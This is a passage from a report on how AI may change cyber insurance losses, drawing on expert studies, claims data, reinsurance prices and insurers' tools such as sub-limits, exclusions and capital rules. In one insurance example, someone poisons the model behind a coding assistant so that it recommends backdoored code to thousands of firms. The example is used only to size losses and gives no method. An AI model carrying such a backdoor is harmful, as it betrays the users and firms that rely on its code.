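Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. When the researchers compared the two methods on the ransomware scenario, the AI's probabilities were close to the human ones, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower, by up to 70%. Overall, the humans predicted a much larger increase in risk than the AI did, in some comparisons more than ten times as large.

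With the AI systems of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most in amateur phishing. It fell for espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attribute these declines partly to the AI estimators' estimate that current tools would slow skilled attackers. The estimators' ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which lowered the average. Expected harm was significantly higher overall when AI could solve every test, and that case is probably the better guide to the models of late 2026.

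The main driver of the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. AI drew more attackers towards small companies but had little effect on the number targeting large ones, which would raise the frequency of losses more than their severity. Large infrastructure facilities, by contrast, had a bigger increase in attackers than small ones but a smaller increase in successful attacks.

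The range of results widened in almost every scenario as AI improved. These ranges reflect the estimators' uncertainty about the average yearly harm, not how much harm would vary from one year to the next, so the wider ranges do not by themselves support the variance claim.

Murray and colleagues say that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, and that modelling it separately would improve their estimates. Their formula accounts for dependence between the steps of one attack but not between victims. It would give the same expected harm whether 200 companies suffered separate break-ins or were all breached through one flaw on the same day.

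### Estimating losses with no precedent

Both projects start from known kinds of attack, whereas *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses harms that nobody has yet seen or imagined. It warns of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. An insurer that has never seen a catastrophe makes this mistake when it treats its average observed loss as its expected loss.

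They propose that one team write detailed accounts of possible disasters and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would repeat as people thought of new scenarios or saw old ones happen. The two groups should work independently, so that the people who invent a disaster do not also decide how likely it is.

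US terrorism insurance already uses part of this method. In a 2024 data request, a federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The request specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. A cyber equivalent might specify a cloud service, how many hours it is down and the share of customers whose backups fail.

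Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process, in which events occur at random and each causes a random loss. If events occur at an average rate r and each costs Z, then

expected yearly loss = r × E[Z] and variance = r × E[Z²].

Doubling the rate doubles both.

The choice of distribution for Z matters greatly when there is no record. In the simplest version, losses follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. If the average loss is $10 billion, the chance that an event costs more than $100 billion is about 0.005%. Under a power law with the same average and an α of 1.24, the value Dacorogna and colleagues found in French police data, the chance is about 0.75%, more than 150 times as high.

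This method could support or weaken the claim that AI makes extreme losses worse. New scenarios add losses that historical data leave out, but describing a scenario in detail can also show how many unlikely steps a disaster requires. Carpenter and colleagues, who do not forecast cyber losses themselves, expect the method to reduce both complacency and excessive pessimism.

### Weaknesses of the models

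The table compares how the estimates treat the parts of the variance claim.

| Estimate | Average loss | Extreme losses | Dependence between victims | New defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead and Righetti's risk model | Higher | More frequent, same damage per worm | Only within a single worm | Not included |
| Halstead and Righetti's survey | Higher | More frequent, little sign of higher damage per worm | Left to respondents | Left to respondents |
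| Murray and colleagues' nine models | Higher in seven scenarios at late-2025 capabilities | No separate estimate | Not included | Not included |
| Carpenter and colleagues' method | No forecast | Depends on the scenarios | Possible within a scenario | Possible within a scenario |

The expert panels are so small that one or two people can change the results. The second wave of the worm survey had four answers, so the median expert estimate was the midpoint between the middle two. Some experts gave states such as North Korea a 1% to 5% chance of being able to develop elite exploits, while others put the chance above 50%. Larger panels would make the medians more stable but would not resolve a disagreement that comes from missing evidence.

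Benchmark scores are a weak substitute for that evidence. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect success on Cybench or BountyBench to real attacks. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, although the largest increase in risk with late-2025 systems was in phishing. The condition in the worm study is more relevant because it describes what people can do with AI's help, but respondents must still guess how many of those people would attack.

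The assumption that attacks are independent is especially doubtful for worms. The worm model treats the decisions of its five classes of attacker as unrelated, but in 2017 one leak led two states to attack within seven weeks. A new AI model could likewise help many attackers in the same way at once. The worm model also counts only the first major worm of each year, because a first attack could lead either to better defences or to imitation. In 2017 this rule would have included WannaCry, which cost about $1 billion, and excluded NotPetya, which cost about $10 billion.

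Both projects may overstate lasting harm because they give little weight to defence. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to AI's abilities and that defenders do not respond with new measures, because attackers will probably adopt AI faster. Halstead and Righetti expect a new model with better hacking skills to raise the risk of worms for two weeks to three months, while users install patches. They are unsure about the longer-term effect, partly because developers can use AI to remove flaws before they release software. The median respondent thought that safeguards, or a four-month head start for selected defenders, would reduce the chance of a $10 billion worm, but estimates of the reduction varied widely.

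### What would test the variance claim?

A useful model would estimate the full distribution of yearly losses with and without AI, including both ordinary fraud and rare events that hit many victims at once. The worm study covers only one kind of extreme event, and the SaferAI scenarios do not add up to total cyber losses. A fall in ordinary losses could offset a rise in extreme ones, but only a model that includes both could show whether it does.

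A risk model of AI-assisted attacks would need separate estimates of how often attacks occur, how large each loss is and how many victims share a cause. It would also need to distinguish uncertainty about the average loss from variation in losses between years, and to allow defences, including the speed of patching, to change over time.

Even a good model could not confirm the strict version of the claim for the whole world. GovAI's estimate of the yearly cost of cybercrime is uncertain by a factor of ten, so nobody could detect a change of 1% or 2% in the average. An insurer could better test the claim on its own policyholders, because it knows how many there are and what it paid them.

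Researchers can watch for the steps that come before an extreme loss. Halstead and Righetti used an AI model to search Google's list of previously unknown flaws that attackers had exploited. They preliminarily counted about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and five in 2025 alone. All the known developers were states, spyware companies or, in one case, an award-winning security researcher's team. An elite exploit from an ordinary criminal would be early evidence that the bottleneck had weakened, even if no worm followed.

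## What do insurance claims and prices show so far?

Insurance claims and prices do not yet show that AI has made extreme cyber losses more likely, but they probably would not even if it had. The latest full-year claims figures end in December 2025, about three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and very large losses are so rare that a moderate increase in their likelihood could go unnoticed for decades. Prices are more recent, but they depend on how much money insurers and investors want to commit as well as how much risk they see.

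### Claims in 2024 and 2025

The insurer Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) groups policyholders by revenue and gives the number of claims per 100 policies and the average cost of a claim. Multiplying the two gives the average cost per policy. The table adds Coalition's results for more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries, from Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). Coalition's 2024 values are calculated from the percentage changes it reported.

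| Policyholders | Claims per 100 policies, 2024 and 2025 | Average claim, 2024 and 2025 | Change in cost per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chubb, large US companies | 15.2, then 10.0 | $2.2 million, then $4.4 million | +31% |
| Chubb, mid-sized US companies | 6.0, then 5.2 | $619,000, then $759,000 | +6% |
| Chubb, small US companies | 1.2, then 1.4 | $215,000, then $142,000 | −24% |
| Chubb, large companies in Europe and the UK | 2.3, then 1.8 | $1.1 million, then $2.2 million | +50% |
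| Chubb, mid-sized companies in Europe and the UK | 2.0, then 1.5 | $238,000, then $319,000 | +2% |
| Chubb, small companies in Europe and the UK | 0.9, then 1.6 | $51,000, then $83,000 | About tripled |
| Coalition, all customers | 1.50, then 1.54 | $143,000, then $116,000 | −17% |

In the US, Chubb counts companies with at least $1 billion in revenue as large and those with less than $100 million as small. Its main report uses lower cut-offs for Europe, but the *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026) gives the US cut-offs for the same figures, so it is unclear which apply. The EMEA report also states that frequency was at a five-year low for mid-sized and large companies.

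Large US companies made fewer but costlier claims, which is the closest match to the pattern expected if AI raises the variance of losses. If every claim had doubled in size and claims were independent, the standard deviation of these companies' yearly losses would have risen by about a quarter relative to the average. But the average cost per policy also rose by 31%, which does not fit the strict reading that AI raises the variance rather than the average.

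The change also began too early for recent AI models to explain much of it. The average claim from a large US company was only about $650,000 in 2021. Chubb attributes the increase to the cost of business interruption and to lawsuits over data breaches and privacy. The drop in frequency may mean little, because 2024 was an unusually bad year and the 2025 rate was slightly higher than in 2022 and 2023.

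Small companies' claims in the US became slightly more common and much cheaper, which matches Coalition's overall results. In Europe, their claims became much more common and much more severe, and Chubb suggests that criminals were targeting small companies more. If AI had made small companies much more attractive targets everywhere, costs should have risen in the US too, unless better defences offset the effect there.

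Averages also reveal little about the tail, since an average can double whether every claim costs more or only a few cost vastly more. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* reports that over the past five years, an average of ten losses a year in the reinsurer's claims database exceeded $120 million, roughly the amount of cover that large US companies buy. Most came from ransomware, data breaches or privacy violations. Swiss Re gives only the five-year average, so the figure cannot show a trend.

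These large losses come from relatively few companies. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) covers claims from 2020 to 2024. Of the 235 claims from companies with at least $2 billion in revenue, 56 reached $5 million, compared with 66 of the 8,936 claims from smaller companies. The large companies therefore made less than 3% of the claims but almost half of those that reached $5 million.

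All of these firms have something to sell, and that may influence which numbers they publish, though it does not make the numbers wrong. Swiss Re uses its count of large losses to argue that some companies may need twice as much cover. Coalition sells security services along with its insurance, and it credits its lower costs to better security and faster response.

### More ransomware attacks, smaller ransoms

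Ransomware figures appear to conflict because some count attacks and others measure payments. Bolivar's *Fraud overtakes ransomware in cyber risk rankings for insurers* reports that Munich Re's 2026 review found a rise of nearly 50% in publicly reported attacks in 2025. It also cites separate industry data in which attacks rose by 45% and the average ransom payment fell by half. If the share of victims who paid had stayed the same, total ransom payments would have fallen by about 28%.

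*Cygenesis* (2026), by the reinsurance broker Howden Re, reports that criminals named 8,158 victims on sites for leaking stolen data in 2025, up from 1,460 in 2020, while the share of victims who paid a ransom fell sharply.

Ransomware claims can rise even when ransoms fall. The average ransomware claim worldwide rose from $374,400 in 2024 to $713,200 in 2025, according to Aon's *Cyber and E&O*. Munich Re says that most of the financial loss from ransomware comes from business interruption, which a victim suffers whether or not it pays the ransom. Aon also counted 31% fewer ransomware incidents in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, so whether ransomware appears to be becoming more or less frequent depends on whose count one uses.

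### US loss ratios

The broadest claims data come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators collect insurers' annual results. Aon reports that the NAIC loss ratio for cyber insurance was 40.7% in 2023 and 48.9% in 2024. It rose to 53.0% in 2025, according to the credit rating agency AM Best, as reported in *AM Best reports split in US cyber insurance market* (Mixides, 2026). The ratio had not exceeded 50% since ransomware surged during the pandemic.

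Lower prices could explain much of the latest rise in the loss ratio, which goes up when premiums fall even if claims do not change. Aon's North American clients paid 4% to 7% less on average in 2025. With unchanged claims, a price cut of that size would raise the loss ratio from 48.7% to between 50.7% and 52.4%. That would account for about half to six-sevenths of the increase AM Best reported. This is a rough estimate, because insurers earn premiums over the life of a policy, so a price cut takes time to have its full effect.

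The number of claims can also be a poor guide to losses. NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) shows that claims rose by almost 40% in 2024 to nearly 50,000, although the number of policies did not grow. But insurers paid nothing on about three-quarters of the claims they closed. Multiplying premiums by loss ratios suggests that the total cost of claims to US insurers rose by roughly 17% that year.

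Individual insurers' results varied much more than the industry's. Among the 20 largest groups in 2024, loss ratios ranged from 9% at Beazley to 96% at Starr. Both luck and differences in customers contributed to that spread, but one year of data is not enough to show how much each contributed.

Two gaps in the NAIC data particularly affect large losses. Many large companies now cover some or all of their cyber risk through captives, which are insurers they own, and AM Best notes that the NAIC figures exclude these. Liability claims are also rising by about 30% and take longer to settle, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). The 2025 loss ratio could therefore still worsen as lawsuits end.

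### Which claims involve AI?

Insurers cannot yet separate the claims that AI caused from the rest, and most have no system for tracking them. Swiss Re says that AI-related cyber claims "remain limited". Allianz Commercial also finds few confirmed AI losses, but it thinks that many are hidden under other labels, such as cyber, product liability or company directors' liability. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that AI came second in Allianz's survey of business risks but is not among the top 20 causes in its claims data.

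Allianz is building a way to sort AI-related losses by cause. An AI system may do the harm itself, or the loss may come from a legal or management failure involving AI. AI can also speed up an attack or fraud, or make an outage worse because a company depends on it. In one case Allianz handled, a retailer used AI to forecast demand and run its warehouses. An outage that AI did not cause disabled the platform, and staff had to switch to paper, which led to wrong orders and delays.

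Better labels on claims would still miss some of AI's effect. An investigator may be able to identify a deepfake, but a well-written phishing email looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. If AI lets a criminal attack twice as many firms with familiar methods, the resulting claims may all look ordinary. Labels on claims also leave out the attacks that AI-assisted defences prevented. Chubb credits AI with helping to reduce the frequency of claims in Europe but does not estimate by how much.

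The most useful comparison would be between total claims with and without AI, but nobody can observe what claims would have been without it. Insurers could instead compare similar customers that adopted AI defences at different times. That might show the benefit to each firm, but it would miss any change in attacks that affects all of them equally.

People in the insurance industry had mixed impressions in mid-2026. In interviews by Dyson (2026) for S&P Global, a manager at the insurer QBE reported more frequent claims, while a broker at Marsh described UK claims as "relatively benign". An executive at the insurer Markel said AI had so far mostly produced more convincing emails and deepfakes. He had seen little sign of the mass claims insurers fear from AI agents that find and exploit flaws.

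### The jump in ordinary losses in 2019

Cyber insurers can have a very bad year without a catastrophe. In April 2026, shortly after the Mythos announcement, CyberCube published estimates of the chance that a loss ratio will be 10, 20 or 30 points above plan. These estimates cover changes in the number and size of claims. CyberCube warns that falling prices could make such misses more likely.

Its precedent for a 30-point miss is the ransomware surge of 2019. CyberCube's staff saw claims rise during the year, but insurers as a group did not recognise how bad it had been until they published their accounts in early 2020. They then raised prices and, more slowly, tightened their requirements for customers. Total US cyber premiums grew by 61% in 2021 and 48% in 2022, according to NAIC.

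In Gen Re's portfolio, 30 points of loss ratio equals $45 million. An extra 180 claims of ordinary size would add 30 points to the loss ratio, and would raise the claim rate from 2% to 3.8%. Those claims could come from many criminals using different flaws on different days.

If a year like that had a 3% chance of happening, and claims were otherwise independent, the standard deviation of the insurer's yearly losses would rise from $3.5 million to about $8.5 million, making the variance almost six times as high. But only one year in 200 would cost more than about $100 million, whereas a shared attack on 4,000 policyholders would cost $1 billion. AI could therefore make insurers' results much more volatile without making catastrophes any worse.

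The two kinds of volatility also call for different responses. The insurer loses part of its premium income in a year with 380 ordinary claims and can charge more the next year, but a $1 billion attack may leave it insolvent. CyberCube aims to model both sudden spikes in ordinary losses and lasting changes in catastrophe risk. One setting of its catastrophe model simulates a period when attacks are easier to launch.

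The US loss ratio rose by about eight points in 2024 and four in 2025. CyberCube estimates a one-in-four chance that an insurer's results will miss its plan by ten points. Both rises were smaller than that, although they are measured against the previous year rather than a plan. The annual results so far would not have been surprising before AI.

### Prices for ordinary and catastrophe cover

If AI had worsened only rare, extreme losses, catastrophe cover should have become more expensive relative to ordinary cover. Suppose Gen Re's portfolio has $50 million a year in ordinary losses and a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion attack that hits many policyholders at once, and a reinsurer pays everything above $100 million in a year. The total expected loss is $60 million a year, including $9.5 million for the reinsurer. If the chance of the attack doubles, the total rises by 17% and the reinsurer's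 expected loss doubles. If ordinary losses rise by half instead, the total rises by 42% and the reinsurer's expected loss by only 3%.

The price of reinsurance for bad years has fallen much faster than the price of ordinary policies. If the only change were a heavier tail of losses, we would expect prices to move in the opposite direction.

| Type of cover | Date | Price change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
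| Cyber policies worldwide | 2025 | About −13% | Swiss Re |
| Cyber policies worldwide | 2026 | −5% | Swiss Re |
| Cyber reinsurance for a bad year, from any cause | 1 January 2026 | −32%, adjusted for risk | Gallagher Re |
| US cyber reinsurance | 1 April 2026 | About −32% | Gallagher Re |
| North American catastrophe reinsurance, mainly for natural disasters | Mid-2026 | −20% to −25% or more | Gallagher Re |

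The January figure comes from Brooke and Burn (2026), in *2026 update to the Gallagher Re Cyber Risk Adjusted Rating (RAR) Index*, and Reinsurance News reported the April one. The index, from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, tracks aggregate excess-of-loss reinsurance, which pays the part of an insurer's total claims for the year above an agreed amount. This reinsurance would pay after a wave of ordinary ransomware like the one that began around 2018, as well as after a single catastrophe.

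The index is therefore closer to a price for volatility in general than for catastrophes. Brooke and Burn leave out pure catastrophe cover because it is new and "inconsistently priced". Buyers and sellers define an event differently, disagree about the risk of extreme losses and have few past events to compare.

The index adjusts for risk by comparing the price of reinsurance with Gallagher Re's own estimate of the losses it covers, which makes the index harder to interpret. If prices stayed the same but that estimate rose by 47%, the index would also fall by 32%. Brooke and Burn attribute the January fall to an oversupply of capacity, the amount of cover that reinsurers are willing to sell, but the index alone cannot show whether cover became cheaper or risk increased.

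When investors have surplus capital, the price of catastrophe cover can fall even as the expected loss rises. The price has two parts: the expected loss and a reward for tying up capital and accepting uncertainty. Suppose investors charge 10% of the amount they put at risk when the expected loss is 1%, which leaves a reward of nine percentage points. If the expected loss doubles to 2% but competition cuts the reward to six points, the price falls to 8%.

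There is good evidence that capital was plentiful. At the January renewals, reinsurers offered far more cyber cover than insurers wanted to buy (Musselwhite, 2026). By the middle of the year, the whole reinsurance market had record capital, according to Howard (2026), in *Cedents Find Competitive Market Conditions at Midyear Reinsurance Renewals*. Natural-catastrophe reinsurance prices also fell, according to Evans (2026), in *Appetite for reinsurance brings moment for creativity. NA cat rates 20-25%+ down*. AI's hacking ability does not affect hurricanes, so this suggests that most of the fall in cyber reinsurance prices came from plentiful capital.

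Another explanation is that catastrophe cover was overpriced to begin with, and the fall in prices is partly a correction. Catastrophe bonds offer some support for this view. Investors in these bonds earn a spread, which is extra interest for taking on the risk, and lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. A Howden Re chart shows nine cyber bonds with spreads from 7% to 13.25% and expected losses of no more than 2.5% a year. Even at that maximum, the spreads would be roughly three to five times the modelled loss.

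Howden Re says cyber bonds have paid more because they are new and complex, and that the difference has narrowed in recent deals as investors get used to them. Coalition's *After Mythos* argues that insurers have absorbed past shared events, including NotPetya and MOVEit, better than theories of correlated risk predict. It attributes this to the variety of systems companies use and the limited supply of skilled attackers. It also says AI will test those protections and probably make the tail somewhat heavier.

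But a high spread does not prove that cover is overpriced. The expected loss comes from a model based on few past catastrophes, and investors may be charging for the chance that the model is wrong. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* says that uncertainty about the tail keeps investors cautious. If the true expected loss were three times the model's estimate, most of the apparent excess on some of these bonds would disappear.

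The bonds also provide almost no price information from after the Mythos announcement. By mid-July 2026, S&P had counted only one new cyber deal that year, in which the reinsurer Hannover Re bought $35 million of protection against major cloud outages. Cyber bonds made up 0.19% of new catastrophe bonds in that period. S&P says insurers had little reason to turn to investors because traditional reinsurance was so cheap.

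Prices in the ordinary cyber market have also fallen while losses rose. Howden Re found that they fell most for the largest companies, where insurers competed hardest to sell the top layers of cover, which pay only after a very large loss. Chubb's claims costs rose most for large companies in the US, so competition seems to have affected prices more than claims did. Insurance Times (2026) reported that premiums for clients of the insurance broker Lockton fell by 11% in 2025 despite 20% more incidents, which Lockton called "a rare divergence between underlying risk and insurance pricing".

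Prices can stay too low for years. Howden Re compares cyber with insurance for company directors, where prices kept falling even though insurers lost money for several years, partly because the true cost emerged slowly through lawsuits. Cyber prices rose quickly after 2019 because most losses then fell directly on policyholders and insurers settled them fast. Liability claims are now a growing share of the total, which could make prices respond more slowly this time. US cyber prices were still falling in September 2026, although *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) reported signs that they were near their floor.

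Reinsurance brokers disagree about how AI will affect cyber losses. Howden Re expects it mainly to make losses more frequent, without a sudden jump in the size of individual events. In *Cyber risk in the age of AI*, written for the rival broker Marsh Re, Cordonnier and Davis say that faster attacks on widely used software could cause losses for many policyholders at once. They see this correlation between losses as the main issue and suggest that some insurers may want much more protection. Marsh Re has a commercial interest in that suggestion because it helps insurers buy such protection.

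### How long would a heavier tail take to detect?

A direct test would estimate the tail index α from large losses before and after the arrival of AI models that can find and exploit flaws. Suppose α is 1.5 for losses above $120 million, which is within the range of published estimates. At the ten losses a year that Swiss Re reports, five years provide 50 losses. The standard error of the Hill estimate is then

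α/√k = 1.5/√50 = 0.21.

A fall in α from 1.5 to 1.3 would be smaller than this error. To detect it at two standard errors, an analyst would need a standard error of 0.1, which requires

k = (1.5/0.1)² = 225 losses.

At ten a year, that would take more than 22 years. Even then, random variation would hide a real fall of that size about half the time.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the analyst knows the earlier α exactly. If the earlier estimate comes from only 50 losses, its error is too large for the analyst to detect a fall of 0.2 by this standard, however many losses follow. With the same 50 earlier losses, detecting a fall from 1.5 to 1.0 would take about 57 later losses, or roughly six years.

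A lower threshold would provide more data. NetDiligence recorded 122 claims of at least $5 million over five years, and at that rate 225 would accumulate in about nine years. But policy limits cap many claims, and a lower threshold can bias the estimate. The formula also assumes that losses are independent, and 30 large losses from one attack would provide much less information than 30 from separate attacks.

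Counting large losses could give an earlier warning. If losses above $1 million follow a power law and their number stays the same, a fall in α from 1.5 to 1.3 would raise the number above $120 million from ten a year to about 26. An increase that large would almost never happen by chance. A general rise in attacks could produce the same count, but it would also produce 2.6 times as many losses above $1 million. Insurers could tell the two causes apart by publishing yearly counts at both thresholds, adjusted for long-run growth in loss sizes.

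## How do insurers limit losses they cannot price?

It would take years to learn whether AI has made extreme losses more likely, and insurers have to stay solvent in the meantime. They therefore limit how much one event can cost them, whatever its probability, and hold capital or buy reinsurance to cover the rest. These methods protect insurers but leave much of the loss with policyholders and, in the worst cases, with governments.

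### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. Gen Re illustrates the difference with two urns, an idea it takes from Daniel Ellsberg. Each urn holds 20 marbles. The first has one amber marble and 19 blue ones, so a bet that pays $100 for drawing amber is worth $5. Nobody knows how many marbles in the second urn are amber, so the same bet there could be worth anything from nothing to $100. The seller would not know what to charge for the second bet, but would know that the payout could not exceed $100.

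Gen Re compares ordinary cyber claims to the urn with known contents and much of the extreme tail to the urn with unknown contents. Catastrophe models also produce probabilities for extreme events, but Gen Re argues that these rest partly on assumptions because there is no record to estimate them from. Currat and colleagues note that models from different vendors can give different results for the same policies. After a 2022 stress test, the UK's insurance supervisor urged the market to develop a consensus on how likely the test's extreme cyber scenarios were.

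Knight's distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty is less sharp in practice. An insurer that covers an unprecedented event has to set a premium, so it relies on some estimate of the event's probability, even if only a guess. Limiting the payout reduces what the insurer loses if that estimate is wrong.

### A cap that needs no probability

In Gen Re's example, 4,000 of the insurer's 10,000 policyholders use the same AI coding assistant. Someone poisons the model behind the assistant, so the code it recommends contains a backdoor, a hidden way into the customer's systems. If attackers used the backdoor against all 4,000 policyholders and each claimed the full $2 million limit, the insurer would owe $8 billion, or 53 times its annual premium.

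A sub-limit is a lower maximum for one type of loss. Gen Re considers a sub-limit of $100,000 per policy for losses that come from a shared software source. The most that one such event could add to the loss ratio is then

largest number of policyholders who depend on one provider × sub-limit ÷ annual premium

= 4,000 × $100,000 ÷ $150 million = 267%.

The insurer would owe at most $400 million. The calculation uses a count, a limit and a premium, but no probability.

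The sub-limit also makes it less important to know the probability of a large event. Without it, an event that cost $8 billion would add $80 million a year to the expected loss if its annual probability were 1%, and $400 million if it were 5%. With the sub-limit, those figures would be $4 million and $20 million.

The contract has to define which events count as widespread. The industry's model wording applies when the cause of a loss affects at least a set number of outside computer systems. The suggested number is five, but each insurer can change it. A low number protects the insurer, but a policyholder's maximum payout could fall from $2 million to $100,000 because the same attack hit a few other organisations.

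The cap applies to each event, so two poisoned tools in one year could cost the insurer twice as much unless the contract also limits the yearly total. Some correlated losses might not qualify as widespread events. In a September 2026 study, the research organisation RAND warns of a "legal shock", in which a court ruling or enforcement action exposes many companies to claims over a common use of AI (reported in Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). A clause that counts affected computers might not limit those claims.

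### Hidden dependencies

The 267% figure is only as reliable as the insurer's map of which policyholders depend on which providers. Some shared providers are easy to identify. Three companies process 97% of the world's credit card transactions, according to a study by the Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics described by Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*. Others are much harder to find. Currat and colleagues say that insurers know little about their customers' suppliers and even less about those suppliers' own suppliers.

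AI adds dependencies that customers may not know about. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) describes research by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, which found that apparently independent AI systems often share infrastructure, data and ways of making decisions. So even if a company uses several AI providers, their systems may fail together.

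Suppose another 3,000 of Gen Re's policyholders use a different coding assistant that runs on the same poisoned model. The event could then cost $700 million, or 467% of premium. Even without any map, the insurer could owe at most $1 billion for one event, or 667% of premium, because it has only 10,000 policies at $100,000 each.

### Exclusions

Insurers exclude some losses entirely. Lloyd's of London requires standalone cyber policies sold in its market to exclude losses from state-backed attacks and to include a robust way to attribute an attack to a state. Attribution is often difficult, and Currat and colleagues note that courts may not yet have tested the wording of these exclusions. Many policies also exclude losses from failures of infrastructure such as electricity grids and undersea cables.

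An exclusion limits losses only under the policy that contains it. About 85% of insured losses from NotPetya came through property policies that neither included nor excluded cyberattacks. Insurers have since clarified many of their policies, and in the UK's 2022 stress test this "silent" cover accounted for only about 7% of losses in each scenario.

AI could create the same problem again. RAND found that most insurers' policies neither cover nor exclude AI losses explicitly, which makes disputes more likely. Other insurers are seeking exclusions. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a news report that US state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. These exclusions mainly affect general and professional liability, while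 standalone cyber policies still usually cover security breaches that involve AI.

### Reinsurance and catastrophe bonds

Reinsurers also limit their losses in advance. Most cyber reinsurance is quota share, in which the reinsurer takes a fixed share of an insurer's premiums and claims. According to Gen Re, many of these contracts cap the reinsurer's payments at about 300% of the premium it receives, and few go above 400%.

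Suppose a reinsurer takes half of Gen Re's example book, so it receives $75 million in premium and pays at most $225 million. The table adds $50 million of ordinary claims to the cost of the coding-assistant event.

| Event | Total claims for the year | Reinsurer pays | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 policyholders, no sub-limit | $8.05 billion | $225 million | About $7.8 billion |
| 4,000 policyholders, $100,000 sub-limit | $450 million | $225 million | $225 million |
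| 7,000 policyholders, $100,000 sub-limit | $750 million | $225 million | $525 million |

With the sub-limit and an accurate map of dependencies, total claims reach 300% of premium, and the insurer and the reinsurer share them equally. If the insurer has missed a dependency, it pays everything above the reinsurer's cap.

S&P Global Ratings reports that reinsurers increasingly offer excess-of-loss cover, which pays only for losses above an agreed amount. That amount can apply to one event or to the whole year's claims. For example, event cover might pay up to $300 million of the cost above $100 million. It would pay $300 million if the coding-assistant event cost $400 million, but nothing in a year with 180 extra unrelated claims. Claims in that year would total $95 million, so cover for yearly claims above $70 million would pay $25 million.

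Reinsurance spreads an insurer's risk but concentrates many insurers' risks in a few companies. Insurers passed roughly 50% to 75% of global cyber premiums to reinsurers between 2022 and 2024, according to Currat and colleagues, and the five largest reinsurers accounted for 62% of premiums in 2025. One event could therefore lead many insurers to claim against the same few reinsurers.

Catastrophe bonds bring in money from other investors. Hannover Re's cloud-outage bond is parametric, so its payout depends on a measured feature of the event, such as the length of the outage, rather than on the insurer's actual claims. S&P says investors in cyber bonds mostly want to cover remote, extreme events. They also worry that their money could stay locked up while claims develop.

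Cyber bonds make up only 1.3% of the outstanding market for catastrophe bonds and similar securities. Hannover Re's $35 million bond would cover less than a tenth of a $400 million loss. The Geneva Association argues that for the cyber bond market to grow substantially, it would need more standardised policies, better risk models and easier trading for investors.

### Capital requirements

Regulators require insurers to hold capital for unusually bad years, and the amount depends on the size of rare, extreme losses as well as the average loss. The EU's Solvency II rules use the 99.5% value at risk (VaR) over one year, the loss that only one year in 200 exceeds. The Swiss Solvency Test uses the 99% tail value at risk (TVaR), the average loss in the worst 1% of years.

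A change in the tail can therefore raise the capital requirement even if expected claims stay the same. Suppose, as before, that AI cuts Gen Re's ordinary claims by a fifth but creates a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion attack. The expected loss is still $50 million. If premiums cover that amount, the capital needed for losses above it rises from about $9 million to $990 million under either rule. If investors want a 10% return on the extra capital, it costs $98 million a year, almost twice the expected claims.

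This example treats the cyber policies as a separate company. A large insurer would need less extra capital, because a cyberattack is unlikely to happen in the same year as its worst hurricane or earthquake losses.

The rules can also require very different amounts of capital, because VaR, the EU measure, ignores attacks rarer than its cut-off. For a $2.5 billion attack with a 0.4% yearly chance, the EU measure would require almost no capital beyond the expected loss, while the Swiss measure would require about $1 billion.

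Both measures need probabilities for events that have never happened. Supervisors therefore also use scenarios, which let an insurer test whether it could pay for a particular event without knowing how likely the event is. Bermuda's regulator requires insurers to analyse worst cases such as global ransomware campaigns and the failure of a major cloud provider. New York's regulator expects insurers to run stress tests based on unlikely but realistic catastrophes.

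### Who pays for the rest?

A sub-limit reduces the insurer's loss without reducing the damage. If the $1 billion attack hits 4,000 policyholders and costs each $250,000, a $100,000 sub-limit means the insurer pays $400 million and the policyholders bear the other $600 million, or $150,000 each. The insurer's capital requirement falls by about 60%.

Victims may recover little of that from the company that supplied the AI. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other leading developers offer similar terms. A customer that paid $50,000 for the coding assistant could recover at most that amount, so it would still bear $100,000 of its loss.

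Large companies can also suffer losses far above their cover. Currat and colleagues cite an anecdotal estimate that their insurance limits reach about $750 million. UnitedHealth put the cost of the 2024 attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare at $2.87 billion, and the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost an estimated $2.5 billion. Swiss Re warns that AI adoption could produce losses above the limits insurers set using past experience. Companies may therefore want higher limits just as insurers have more reason to cap shared losses.

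If many companies simultaneously suffer losses they cannot absorb, governments face pressure to help. Some countries already have public-private terrorism insurance schemes that cover cyberattacks, but not every kind of cyber catastrophe. The UK's Pool Re covers physical damage from cyberterrorism, and the US programme applies only if officials certify an attack as terrorism. A faulty update or an ordinary criminal attack could cause enormous losses without qualifying for either.

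### The case for a public backstop

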